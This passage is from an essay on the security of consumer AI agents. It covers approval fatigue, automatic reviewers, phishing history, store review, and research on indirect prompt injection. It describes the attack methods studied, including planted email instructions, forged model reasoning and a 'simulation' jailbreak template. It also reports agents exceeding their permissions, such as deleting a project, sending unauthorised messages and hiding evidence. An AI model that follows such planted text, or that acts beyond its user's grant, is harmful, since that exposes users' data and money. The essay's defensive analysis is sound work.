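Yan's figures let us apply Herley's reasoning to agents. People asked to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each request and blocked about 60 percent of overreach. Suppose that one request in 1,000 at home is overreach (an invented figure). Answering 1,000 requests takes 2.2 hours, so blocking one bad action takes the user about 3.7 hours. If the user's time is worth $20 an hour, reading the requests is worthwhile only if the average bad action would cost more than about $73. A deleted mailbox would cost far more than that, but an unwanted insurance policy would not.

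### People who work with software

Yan's experiment had no expert group, so it can't show that novices are worse at this than experts. Other evidence suggests that experts are not very good at it either.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, used to ask for approval before many of its actions. Partway through a coding session, the test replaced one ordinary request on the tester's screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

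That decline is consistent with habituation, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. The 13.6 percent may be too low for programmers at work, because the testers were not handling their own code and Anthropic was making a case for replacing these requests. It also can't be compared directly with the 59.6 percent in Yan's experiment, because it is much easier to judge the purchase of a lounge pass than a line of code.

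In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests. As with Vista, most of those requests are harmless, so we can't tell from the approval rate alone how many people read them. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting a task. Programmers often reject a plan only because they wanted something different. Still, the rejection rate suggests that people do read when a question is infrequent and concerns the whole job.

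Software workers describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 of them and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 percent said they approved by default, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. Self-reports probably overstate care. The answers may be more useful as a guide to what specialists consider dangerous, since 58.9 percent said they would never give an agent access to their email or other personal information, which is access that household agents depend on.

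Scrutiny may fall over months as well as within a session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews over seven months, the share that reviewers approved rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth. Their comments on individual lines of code fell by 22 percent. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell.

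The obvious alternative is that the agents improved and reviewers rightly trusted them more. Yu and colleagues prefer habituation because comments fell along with refusals, but better code would need fewer comments too, and they did not measure its quality. Reviewers also still withhold approval more than half the time. Code review requires a considered judgement on finished work, and people seem to stay more careful doing it than answering a stream of small requests.

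The simplest response to too many approval requests is to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of AI agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 were cases of confirmed harm and the rest were demonstrated attacks or known weaknesses. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often through a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31, the agent asked, but the request did not reveal what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

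The coding agent Cursor had an optional protection against deletion. One user turned it off so that the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

Automatic approval was on in 80 of the reported mishaps, or 28 percent. Anthropic found that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started with approval requests switched off. These figures do not establish that automatic approval is more dangerous than answering requests. They cover different products and dates, but if they are roughly comparable, automatic approval was about as common in the mishaps as in ordinary use, which would make sense if people who answer requests approve nearly all of them anyway.

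### Requests that explain more

Users may approve a bad request because it looks fine. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only if they know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

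*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fuller approval request helps. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Twenty volunteers saw each version.

| What the request showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
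| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved bad requests less than half as often with the last version as with the first. Most of that drop came from giving them the facts. Arranging the facts around their combined effect seemed to reduce approvals by about 8 points more than the plain log did, but the true difference could be anywhere from 20 points better to 4 points worse. In the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either the arranged facts or the plain log.

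The volunteers were unpaid and came from social media, and Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance. Half the requests were bad, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. The best version of the request also took twice as long to answer as the short one. For somebody who gets 100 requests a day, that adds 28 minutes, which few people would put up with for long. Fuller requests therefore make sense only for an agent that asks rarely.

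An agent can ask for approval less often if its mistakes can be undone. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can work without interruption and see what each command did, and the user reviews the result once at the end. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden damaging effects. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

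Among the reports of real harm where the outcome was known, 40 percent involved losses that nobody could fully recover, so the ability to undo changes would help considerably, but it can't retrieve a leaked password or a sent message. For actions that can wait, Yan suggests a short countdown that lets the user cancel. Some email programs already delay sending for a few seconds for this reason.

### What products offer

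Two surveys in 2026 compared how agents handle permissions. Wang and colleagues looked at 21 agents in commercial or public use, 26 security add-ons and 59 research papers, as of April, and sorted the protections into five kinds.

| Protection | What the user does | Agents that have it, of 21 | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on scope | Chooses which folders, apps or sites the agent may use | 16 | 4 |
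| Approval requests | Allows or refuses individual actions | 15 | 5 |
| Written rules | Describes what the agent may and may not do | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labels | Marks sources of data as trusted or untrusted | 0 | 8 |
| Intent checks | Nothing, because software compares each action with the user's request | 0 | 5 |

They conclude that people must stay involved. An instruction such as "fix this bug" leaves out most of what the user would object to, and no model can recover facts that nobody gave it. The same tricks may also work on a model that guards another model. But they admit that the current ways of involving people work badly. Approval requests wear people out, users loosen the limits on an agent's scope each time they click "always allow", and many written rules work only if the agent follows them.

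The experiments suggest that approval requests are a weaker safeguard than Wang and colleagues believe. They rate the requests as strong because every sensitive action waits for the user's consent. But consent only guarantees that someone clicked a button, and Yan's participants clicked "allow" for 40 to 67 percent of the overreach they saw.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals and tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. They looked for proposals that asked little of the user, stated permissions precisely and enforced them with ordinary software that gives the same answer every time. None of the 21 did all three. The commercial agents mostly made users choose between frequent requests and a model that decided for them.

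Some of the controls were misleading. Under a setting labelled "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, because an automatic reviewer had decided that the user's message implied permission. The user could turn this reviewer off only by blocking the tool altogether. In Claude Cowork, users who had granted access to a folder could not withdraw it within the session. OpenAI's Codex had a clear switch for automatic review, but it applied to every tool at once. ChatGPT's agent mode worked in a remote browser, and the researchers could find no permission settings for that browser.

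These tests predate Muse, dots and the later changes to Claude, so the details may be out of date. A novice who sees "Needs approval" would still expect the product to ask before acting, and would have no reason to check whether it does.

### Letting a model decide

Automatic review lets a second model approve or block actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes one such system. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. For other actions, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions. A quick first check flags doubtful actions, and a slower second check reviews them.

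When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to ordinary approval requests. Many blocked actions therefore never reach the user, whereas in Yan's experiment every doubtful action went to a person who was likely to approve it.

In the test with 1,053 testers, the automatic reviewer blocked the dangerous command 937 times, or 89.0 percent, including 800 times when the tester had approved it. The testers stopped only six commands that the reviewer had allowed, so requiring the testers' approval as well would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6 percent.

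The reviewer did worse on real overreach. The March version let through 17 percent of 52 cases in which Anthropic's own staff had refused an action or objected to it afterwards. In these misses it usually detected the danger but treated the user's words as broader permission than they gave. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's stored history. It mistakenly blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. The 52 cases are too few to give a precise rate, and all of them came from programmers.

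Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not clearly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those with human approval and 2.4 percent of those with automatic review. This is weaker evidence than the controlled test because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work.

Anthropic made automatic review the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026. In October it announced the same default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps, which many people who don't work in software use. In April, Wang and colleagues had found no agent that checked actions against the user's intent, although Anthropic's reviewer already came close to fitting that description in March.

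Michael and Roesner's objection still applies. A user can't see why the reviewer allowed an action and may not know that it made a decision. The reviewer applies its maker's idea of acceptable risk, but some users may be happy for an agent to spend $25 without asking and others may not. People also misjudge requests in different ways, whereas a trick that gets past one copy of the reviewer will probably get past every copy.

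A reviewer could instead learn each user's preferences. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data they would let an assistant share in various situations, then trained a system to predict their answers. The system was right 85.1 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 66.9 percent without any of a user's earlier answers, and about 11 points higher with answers from one to four earlier tasks.

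A system that learns from approvals will also learn from careless ones. If someone approves 97 percent of requests because they have stopped reading, the most accurate prediction of their next answer is yes. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference. Predictions would be safer if they were based on choices people made before they were tired, and if the system could use those predictions to refuse an action but not to approve a risky one.

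For novices, the evidence favours automatic review over a long series of approval requests, with firm limits on what the agent can do and a few requests for decisions only the user can make. Users should also be able to see what the reviewer allowed and make the reviewer stricter. The limits matter because the reviewer will sometimes be wrong, and least privilege still works when nobody is paying attention.

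The best reason to doubt that Vista's history will repeat is that household requests are easier to understand than system prompts. Most people know what it means to spend $300, but few knew what a program wanted with administrator rights. An experiment could test whether people approve bad requests because they are tired of answering or because the requests are obscure. Researchers would have people who don't work in software use an agent until they had answered at least 50 routine requests, then insert one for a plainly unwanted action. The forecast is that more than half will approve it. The forecast fails if the first such experiment with at least 100 participants, published by the end of 2027, finds that most of them refuse. In that case, the poor results so far would be due more to obscure requests than to tired users, and clearer wording would help more than automatic review.

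## Deceiving the user and deceiving the agent

Warnings and approval requests do little to protect a user whom an attacker has already persuaded to act. Social engineering is getting access by deceiving a person instead of breaking software. It works without a flaw in a program, so updates and safe defaults don't stop it. Every newcomer to the internet gave attackers another person to deceive.

### From AOL passwords to bank phishing

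America Online (AOL) brought millions of Americans onto the internet in the 1990s and charged most of them by the hour until the end of 1996. People who wanted free access signed up with invented credit card numbers. When AOL began checking the numbers in 1995, these people tried to steal paying members' passwords instead. A thief would send a member an instant message, claim to work in AOL's billing department and ask for the password to "verify" the account. A program called AOHell sent such messages automatically, and by early 1996 its users were calling the practice phishing.

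The trick worked best on newcomers. Anybody who had run a computer system knew that its administrators don't need a user's password. AOL eventually put a line in its message window saying that its staff would never ask for one.

On 4 May 2000, office workers around the world began receiving an email with the subject "ILOVEYOU" and an attached program that looked like a text file. Windows hid most file extensions by default, including the one that showed this file was a program. When someone opened the attachment, it overwrote pictures and other files, then mailed itself to everyone in the victim's Outlook address book. A common estimate is 50 million infections in ten days, though nobody counted them directly.

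Each copy came from someone the recipient knew, so the usual advice to distrust strangers didn't help. The author, a student in Manila named Onel de Guzman, admitted two decades later that he, like the AOL thieves, had wanted passwords for internet access. He couldn't afford to pay for his own.

Phishing for money grew quickly from about 2003, when criminals began copying bank websites. An email warned of a problem with the recipient's account and linked to the copy, which sent any password typed there to the thief. In 2004 the research firm Gartner estimated from a survey that 1.8 million American adults had given information to such a site. Surveys measure rare losses poorly, because a handful of mistaken answers becomes hundreds of thousands of victims when scaled up to a country. In 2007 Florêncio and Herley got a better figure from a browser toolbar on about half a million computers,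 estimating that 0.4 percent of users a year typed a password into a known phishing site.

### Why phishing works, and how little training changes

In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Rachna Dhamija, Doug Tygar and Marti Hearst showed 22 people 20 websites and asked them which were fake. Participants were wrong 40 percent of the time on average. The most convincing fake, a copy of Bank of the West's site at an address with two v's in place of the w, fooled about 90 percent of them. Nearly a quarter never looked at the address bar or any other sign from the browser, and judged sites by their appearance, which an attacker can copy exactly.

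Education, age and hours spent on a computer made no significant difference to the scores, although 22 people are too few to reveal a moderate one. The participants also knew they were looking for fakes, so people who are just trying to pay a bill probably do worse.

Many employers respond with training. In the largest recent test of it, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, sending ten simulated phishing emails over eight months. Depending on their group, employees who clicked saw either a plain error page or one of several lessons. The lessons either were general or explained the email the person had just fallen for, and some were interactive.

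Across the whole experiment, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. Employees who had recently taken the hospital's annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Most people spent a minute or less on the lesson. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click later, but they chose to finish it, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

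The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about updating their Outlook password, while about 31 percent clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. By the end of the study, more than half of the employees had clicked at least once. An attacker who can keep trying will eventually get most people to click, so it is better to use protections that don't depend on anyone noticing the deception, such as a password manager that fills in a password only at the bank's real address.

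### What changes when an agent reads the mail

An attacker can deceive an agent with an indirect prompt injection, or use the agent to deceive its owner.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as social engineering aimed at AI, and the attacks have come to fit that description better over time. Early ones were blunt orders to any AI that read the page. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says newer ones resemble ordinary office correspondence, with a plausible reason for the request and a claim that the assistant has permission. In testing, a 2025 example reported to OpenAI by outside researchers worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's email. Filters that scan incoming text usually miss such messages because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie.

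An agent differs from a human victim in ways that mostly help the attacker. A person deletes most junk mail unread, but an agent asked to sort the inbox reads all of it, including text too faint for a human to see. An agent also acts immediately, whereas ILOVEYOU needed somebody to open the attachment. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in 2025 that let a doctored email extract confidential data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

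Cross also reports that OpenAI's testers found planted instructions that could spread. In simulated workplaces, an agent that followed the instructions copied them into its email replies, files and chat posts, where other agents would read them. ILOVEYOU spread in the same way, except that it relied on a person opening an attachment rather than an agent following instructions. There seems to be no public record of such an outbreak among real users.

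The hospital's employees reacted differently to the same email, but copies of an agent mostly react alike. An attacker can therefore open an account, test messages until one works, and send it to everyone else who has the same agent. Willison, who is generally sceptical of defences against injection, thinks a successful new attack will work only for a short time because the agent's maker can see what happens across all its users.

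An attacker can even fool the program around the model without deceiving the model itself. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, which carries out preset tasks when the user clicks. The software didn't check that the click was real, so another browser extension could fake one and have Claude read the user's Gmail and calendar.

When the owner is the target, the attacker exploits the owner's trust in the agent. People have learned to be wary of an unexpected email from a bank, but they asked for their agent's summary of that email and expect it to be honest.

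### How often attacks on agents succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in such attacks, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2 percent) succeeded. The 41 scenarios included shopping, health care, home automation and programming. To count as a success, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, leave no trace of it in the agent's final answer to the user.

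The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Afterwards the organisers tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model in the competition and on two models that had not been in it.

| Model | Attempts that worked in the competition | Known successful attacks that worked when reused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 30% |
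| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | did not take part | 16% |

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. A criminal writing to a stranger's agent knows much less.

In another respect, the rates make the models look too safe, because they count every failed attempt, and a criminal can test messages in private before using them. At 0.5 percent, an attacker needs about 200 attempts on average to find one that works. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the successful attacks worked again when the organisers repeated them on the same model. A criminal who sends out only a message that worked in testing could therefore succeed far more than 0.5 percent of the time, unless the model's maker notices the tests or the message depends on details that differ between users.

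Contestants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The few attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model between 44 and 81 percent of the time. One template, which told the agent that it was in a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Agents that used tools such as mail and shopping were easier to fool than agents that wrote code (4.8 percent against 2.5 percent), which is a concern for household users.

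All these models date from 2025, and newer figures are scarce. Cross gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13 percent for resisting indirect injection and the smaller GPT-6 Luna 95.80 percent. Those numbers come from a blog's reading of OpenAI's safety documentation, so they are third-hand. If they are right, about three in 100 test attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test the company reports, without the extra safeguards used in Anthropic's products.

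No one seems to have published a success rate for attacks on Muse or dots as complete products. A score for the model alone leaves out the reviewers, permissions and monitoring around it, which should make the product safer than the model. It also leaves out flaws in the surrounding program, such as the one in Claude for Chrome.

Human failure rates in the San Diego experiment ranged from about 2 to 31 percent per email, so the better models may already be harder to fool than hospital staff. The comparison is loose because the employees saw ordinary phishing emails and failed by clicking a link, while the models faced specialists competing for prizes and failed by completing a harmful action. It still suggests that having an agent handle the inbox could lower the chance that any one deceptive message succeeds, but the agent will read many more of them and may hold more permissions than its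 owner would use in a day.

### Can the flaw be removed?

In October 2025, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem", as quoted in mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). Researchers have since made two arguments that better training won't be enough to solve it.

Developers put labels around each piece of text so that a model can tell whether it is the user's words, a web page or the model's own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built a detector that uses a model's internal activity to estimate which source the model attributes a passage to. They trained it on identical text under different labels, so it could learn only the effect of the labels. They then gave the model a passage that sounded like its own reasoning but carried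 the user's label. The detector still rated the passage as 85 percent likely to be the model's reasoning, because the passage's style had overridden its label.

Models rely on their own reasoning, so an attacker can mislead them by forging it. In a test where an agent summarised a web page, ordinary planted instructions worked 0 to 2 percent of the time on all but one model. Adding forged reasoning in the model's style raised the rate to between 56 and 70 percent. In related tests, rewriting the forgery in a different style while keeping the same argument cut its success rate from 61 to 10 percent.

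Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injection mainly by recognising attacks they have seen before, so new attacks will keep working. They tested models from 2025, and their result doesn't rule out that a model could learn to follow the labels. But it is a reason to discount good scores on old attacks.

The second argument would apply even to a model that read every label correctly. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of the department has approved it. The agent correctly identifies the email as external, but that doesn't establish whether the approval is real.

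If an agent receives the same evidence for an honest request and a fraudulent one, it must grant both with the same probability, q. The fraud succeeds with probability q and the agent refuses the honest request with probability 1 − q, so the two error rates add up to 1, however intelligent the agent is. An agent that never pays on an unverified claim has q = 0 and blocks every honest refund of this kind.

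The proof doesn't show that such pairs of cases must exist. If the agent can check the approval in the company's records or ask the department head, the evidence in the two cases differs and the problem goes away. Human assistants face the same problem and handle it by phoning to check. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its argument, which shows only that an agent can always be fooled about things it cannot check.

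Their experiments show how much agents currently take on trust. The user asked an email assistant only to summarise messages, and a second AI wrote emails meant to make it send a reply. With up to 15 revisions in each of three tries, the attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios. Emails that had not been revised this way succeeded in 0.67 percent. The attacker usually invented an earlier message in which the user had given permission. The 96.7 percent figure is not a rate of theft, because a success could be as harmless as confirming receipt of a contract.

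The same experiments contain some of the better evidence for progress. When the researchers reused the best emails unchanged on other models, the emails worked 89.3 percent of the time on GPT-5.2 and 63.3 percent on the newer GPT-5.4. In a separate test with no attacker, a colleague's email combined a permitted request with one the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34 percent. When the user had explicitly said that messages to outsiders needed approval, GPT-5.2 sent one without approval in 12 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 never did.

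Gemini improved as well. The reused competition attacks succeeded 45 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent against Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that drop is an artefact, because contestants had developed many of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models do seem to resist known attacks better, but that resistance can fail once an attacker adapts, as it did for Sonnet 4.6, where the success rate went from 0.67 to 96.7 percent.

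OpenAI expects the most intelligent models to eventually resist social engineering better than people do, though using such a model won't always be practical or affordable. People disagree about how much resistance is enough. Willison argues that stopping 99 percent of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1 percent. That standard is right when one successful attack can empty an account, but 99 percent may be good enough for a purchase the bank can reverse. Which situation an agent's owner is in depends on the limits on the agent's permissions.

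Repeating the public competition, which its organisers plan to do regularly, could settle part of this. The forecast is that in the first such competition with at least 100,000 attempts and results published by the end of 2027, contestants will successfully attack every model at least once, but the most resistant model will stop more than 99.5 percent of attempts against it. If any model stops every attempt, the pessimists are wrong about the practical danger. Two years of training will have improved resistance very little if the best model does no better than Opus 4.5 did.

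### Whether users notice

When an agent falls for an attack, its owner may be the only person who can catch it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how often people do. They recruited 303 people online and gave each person three of nine tasks, such as choosing the best job applicant, answering email or booking a taxi. An agent helped with each task, and the researchers had arranged for the agent to go wrong every time. Hidden text in one CV made the agent overrate the applicant. The travel agent added $10 to one company's fare so that its rival looked cheaper. The mail agent sent out personal details and then deleted the evidence.

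Each task's questionnaire asked whether anything in the agent's work had seemed unusual or questionable. In the group with the weakest warning, a single notice at the start, participants answered "yes" or "unsure" 8.6 percent of the time, which Li and colleagues call perceiving the attack. They then had to describe what had seemed wrong, and only 2.7 percent of all answers identified the attack correctly. Someone who thought a cover letter read oddly would count towards the 8.6 percent, but would count towards the 2.7 percent only if they worked out that somebody had tampered with the agent's material.

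The paper presents both figures as shares of participants, but the numbers fit shares of tasks. The weak-warning group had 183 people and therefore 549 tasks. Of those tasks, 8.6 percent is 47 and 2.7 percent is 15, while no whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6 percent. The share of people who perceived an attack at least once was higher. The paper reports 85 of 303 people, or 28 percent, across all the warning groups.

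That is still low, though the study's design could have skewed it either way. Some attacks left almost nothing to see, so missing them was hardly careless. The study had no comparison group with an honest agent, so some of the 8.6 percent may be false alarms. The sample questionnaire later reveals the manipulation, so anyone who filled it in between tasks had reason to be suspicious during the next one.

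Stronger warnings helped. A reminder beside every answer raised the share of tasks in which people noticed something wrong to 20 percent, and an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced suspicious output raised it to 25 percent. The alert worked best when people could check the problem quickly. It raised the rate from 9.8 to 50 percent for web searches, but only from 9.3 to 15 percent for email. It also required suspicious output to be identified beforehand, which real products often won't be able to do. Some participants who missed the attack said the warnings had made them trust the agent more.

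### Are novices the weak point?

People who work in IT noticed slightly less than everyone else in all three warning groups.

| Warning | IT professionals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 6.8% (69 people) | 9.6% (114 people) |
| Reminder beside every answer | 18.4% (29 people) | 21.5% (31 people) |
| Alert that interrupts | 22.2% (21 people) | 26.5% (39 people) |

Li and colleagues call this an "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that specialists focus so closely on the quality of an agent's work that they forget to ask whether someone has interfered with it. The numbers don't show that experts are worse. Combining the three groups gives 44 of 357 tasks (12.3 percent) for the professionals and 84 of 552 (15.2 percent) for everyone else. A gap that size would turn up by chance more than one time in five, and the paper reports no test of it.

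The group sizes raise another doubt, because the method section describes three randomly assigned groups of about 100, while the results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The tasks may have differed too, because the researchers steered the programming tasks towards people with the right background. On one of those tasks, no IT professional noticed anything, compared with 8.1 percent of the other participants, but the percentages suggest that only about 20 professionals did that task.

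The data do support the claim that experts were not much better than novices. This agrees with Dhamija's result on fake websites, and with the professional testers of Claude Code who approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. It also undermines part of the break-even argument, which assumed that novices are easier to fool as well as more numerous. For attacks that go through an agent, novices may be only slightly easier to fool than experts.

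But the non-experts in this study weren't typical novices. Nine in ten of all participants had a degree, and about half used AI every day. A retired bus driver using an agent for the first time might do worse than either group. Experts also have an advantage that the experiment couldn't measure. Users choose what an agent can access before any attack happens, and experts are more likely to keep it away from their bank accounts.

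A larger study could test this. The forecast is that if researchers show a tampered consumer agent to at least 200 people who work in software and 200 who don't, half of whom have never used an agent, the two groups' rates of noticing the tampering will differ by less than 10 percentage points. If the first such study published by the end of 2027 finds a wider gap in the software workers' favour, novices would again look like the weak point.

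### People who never chose an agent

In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. Meta had given the assistant the power to reset passwords, and announced in March that it was extending it to all Facebook and Instagram accounts, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. An attacker asked the assistant to link a new email address to somebody else's account. The assistant then sent that address a code that let the attacker set a new password, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 1 June.

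The hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member, which the attackers defaced with pro-Iranian images. They also took short account names that they claimed could sell for more than half a million dollars in total. Meta's filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected. This Week in Security reports that whoever controlled an account could read its private messages and see its owner's contact details and date of birth.

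The attackers may not have deceived the assistant the way a swindler deceives a clerk. In a letter to the Maine authorities, quoted in *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts* (Devitt, 2026), Meta maintains that the tool worked as intended and blames a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address matched the one on the account. If so, the attackers hardly needed to be persuasive. A human clerk might have balked at such a request, but the dependable remedy is a fixed check that no conversation can get around.

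The victims weren't using an agent, so their skill with agents was irrelevant. A second login step, such as a code sent by text message, seems to have protected people. The attackers said their method failed on accounts that had this step, but Instagram users had to turn it on themselves.

Central control was slower than it should have been. Meta dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, the day the instructions began to spread on the messaging service Telegram. It then disabled the assistant and cancelled the fraudulent reset links, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20000 accounts*. The repair was quick once the method was public, but the attackers had already had 44 days to use it. Some victims told 404 Media that they could not reach a human at Meta to get their accounts back.

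## Malicious add-ons

An attacker who gets someone to install a program doesn't need to deceive that person again. The program can work as described while copying passwords in the background, so trying it out won't reveal the theft. A specialist can read the code, or run the program on a spare machine and watch which files it opens. An untrained user can judge the program only by its name, its description and what other people seem to think of it.

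Those opinions are easy to fake. A short script can download the same file 10,000 times, and an attacker with enough free accounts can write as many reviews as they like. Honest ratings don't help much either, because people rate whether a program works. A video converter that also steals passwords can get five stars if it converts videos well.

### From free disks to browser extensions

In December 1989, about 20,000 people received a floppy disk in the mail with a program that offered information about AIDS. The program asked about the user's habits and estimated their risk of infection, as promised. After the computer had restarted about 90 times, it hid the user's files and demanded $189. The program was a trojan, which is software that looks useful but has a hidden purpose.

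In 1996 Microsoft let web pages install small programs, called ActiveX controls, through Internet Explorer. A control could do anything its user could. Microsoft's main protection was code signing. The developer attached a digital signature, and the browser displayed the developer's name and asked the user whether to continue. A programmer named Fred McLain obtained a certificate and put a valid signature on a control that shut down the Windows 95 computer of anyone who accepted it. In early 1997 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' group, demonstrated a control that added a bank transfer to a user's pending payments in Quicken. A signature confirms who published a program and that nobody has altered it since. That helps to trace a culprit afterwards, but a novice can't learn from it whether the program is safe.

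Toolbars did less damage and were far more common. Companies paid the makers of free software for each toolbar installed alongside it, often through a box already ticked in the installer. In 2011, even Download.com, a well-known site, wrapped the respected network tool Nmap in an installer that offered a toolbar, and Nmap's author objected publicly. In 2015, Kurt Thomas and colleagues found that more than 5 percent of the internet addresses visiting Google's sites showed signs of software that inserted ads into web pages.

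Browser extensions came next. Nav Jagpal and colleagues at Google reported in 2015 that nearly a tenth of the extensions submitted to Chrome's store over three years were malicious. Google removed half of these within 25 minutes. Fewer than 100 escaped early detection, but they infected more than 50 million users.

### What store review achieved and what it cost

Apple opened its App Store in 2008 and checked each app before listing it. iPhone owners could not easily install apps from elsewhere. Google allowed other sources on Android but kept the power to delete apps from people's phones. It used that power in March 2011, after about 260,000 devices had downloaded apps containing a trojan called DroidDream.

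Google's security report for 2018 found harmful apps on 0.08 percent of the Android devices that used only Google's store and on 0.68 percent of those that also installed apps from elsewhere. Google ran the store and defined "harmful", and people who look for apps elsewhere may take more risks in general. Platon Kotzias and colleagues found a smaller gap in a security company's data from 12 million Android devices. Google's store supplied 87 percent of installations and 67 percent of the unwanted ones, while rival stores supplied about 6 and 10 percent. An app from a rival store was therefore more than twice as likely to be unwanted, although most unwanted apps still came from Google's store because it supplied most installations.

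Review also gives the store's owner power over developers and users. Apple took 30 percent of most sales, and in 2019 it removed an app that Hong Kong protesters used to track the police. A company that can remotely delete a trojan from every phone can also delete anything else. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that customers had bought for their Kindles, because the seller had lacked the rights.

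### What a skill contains

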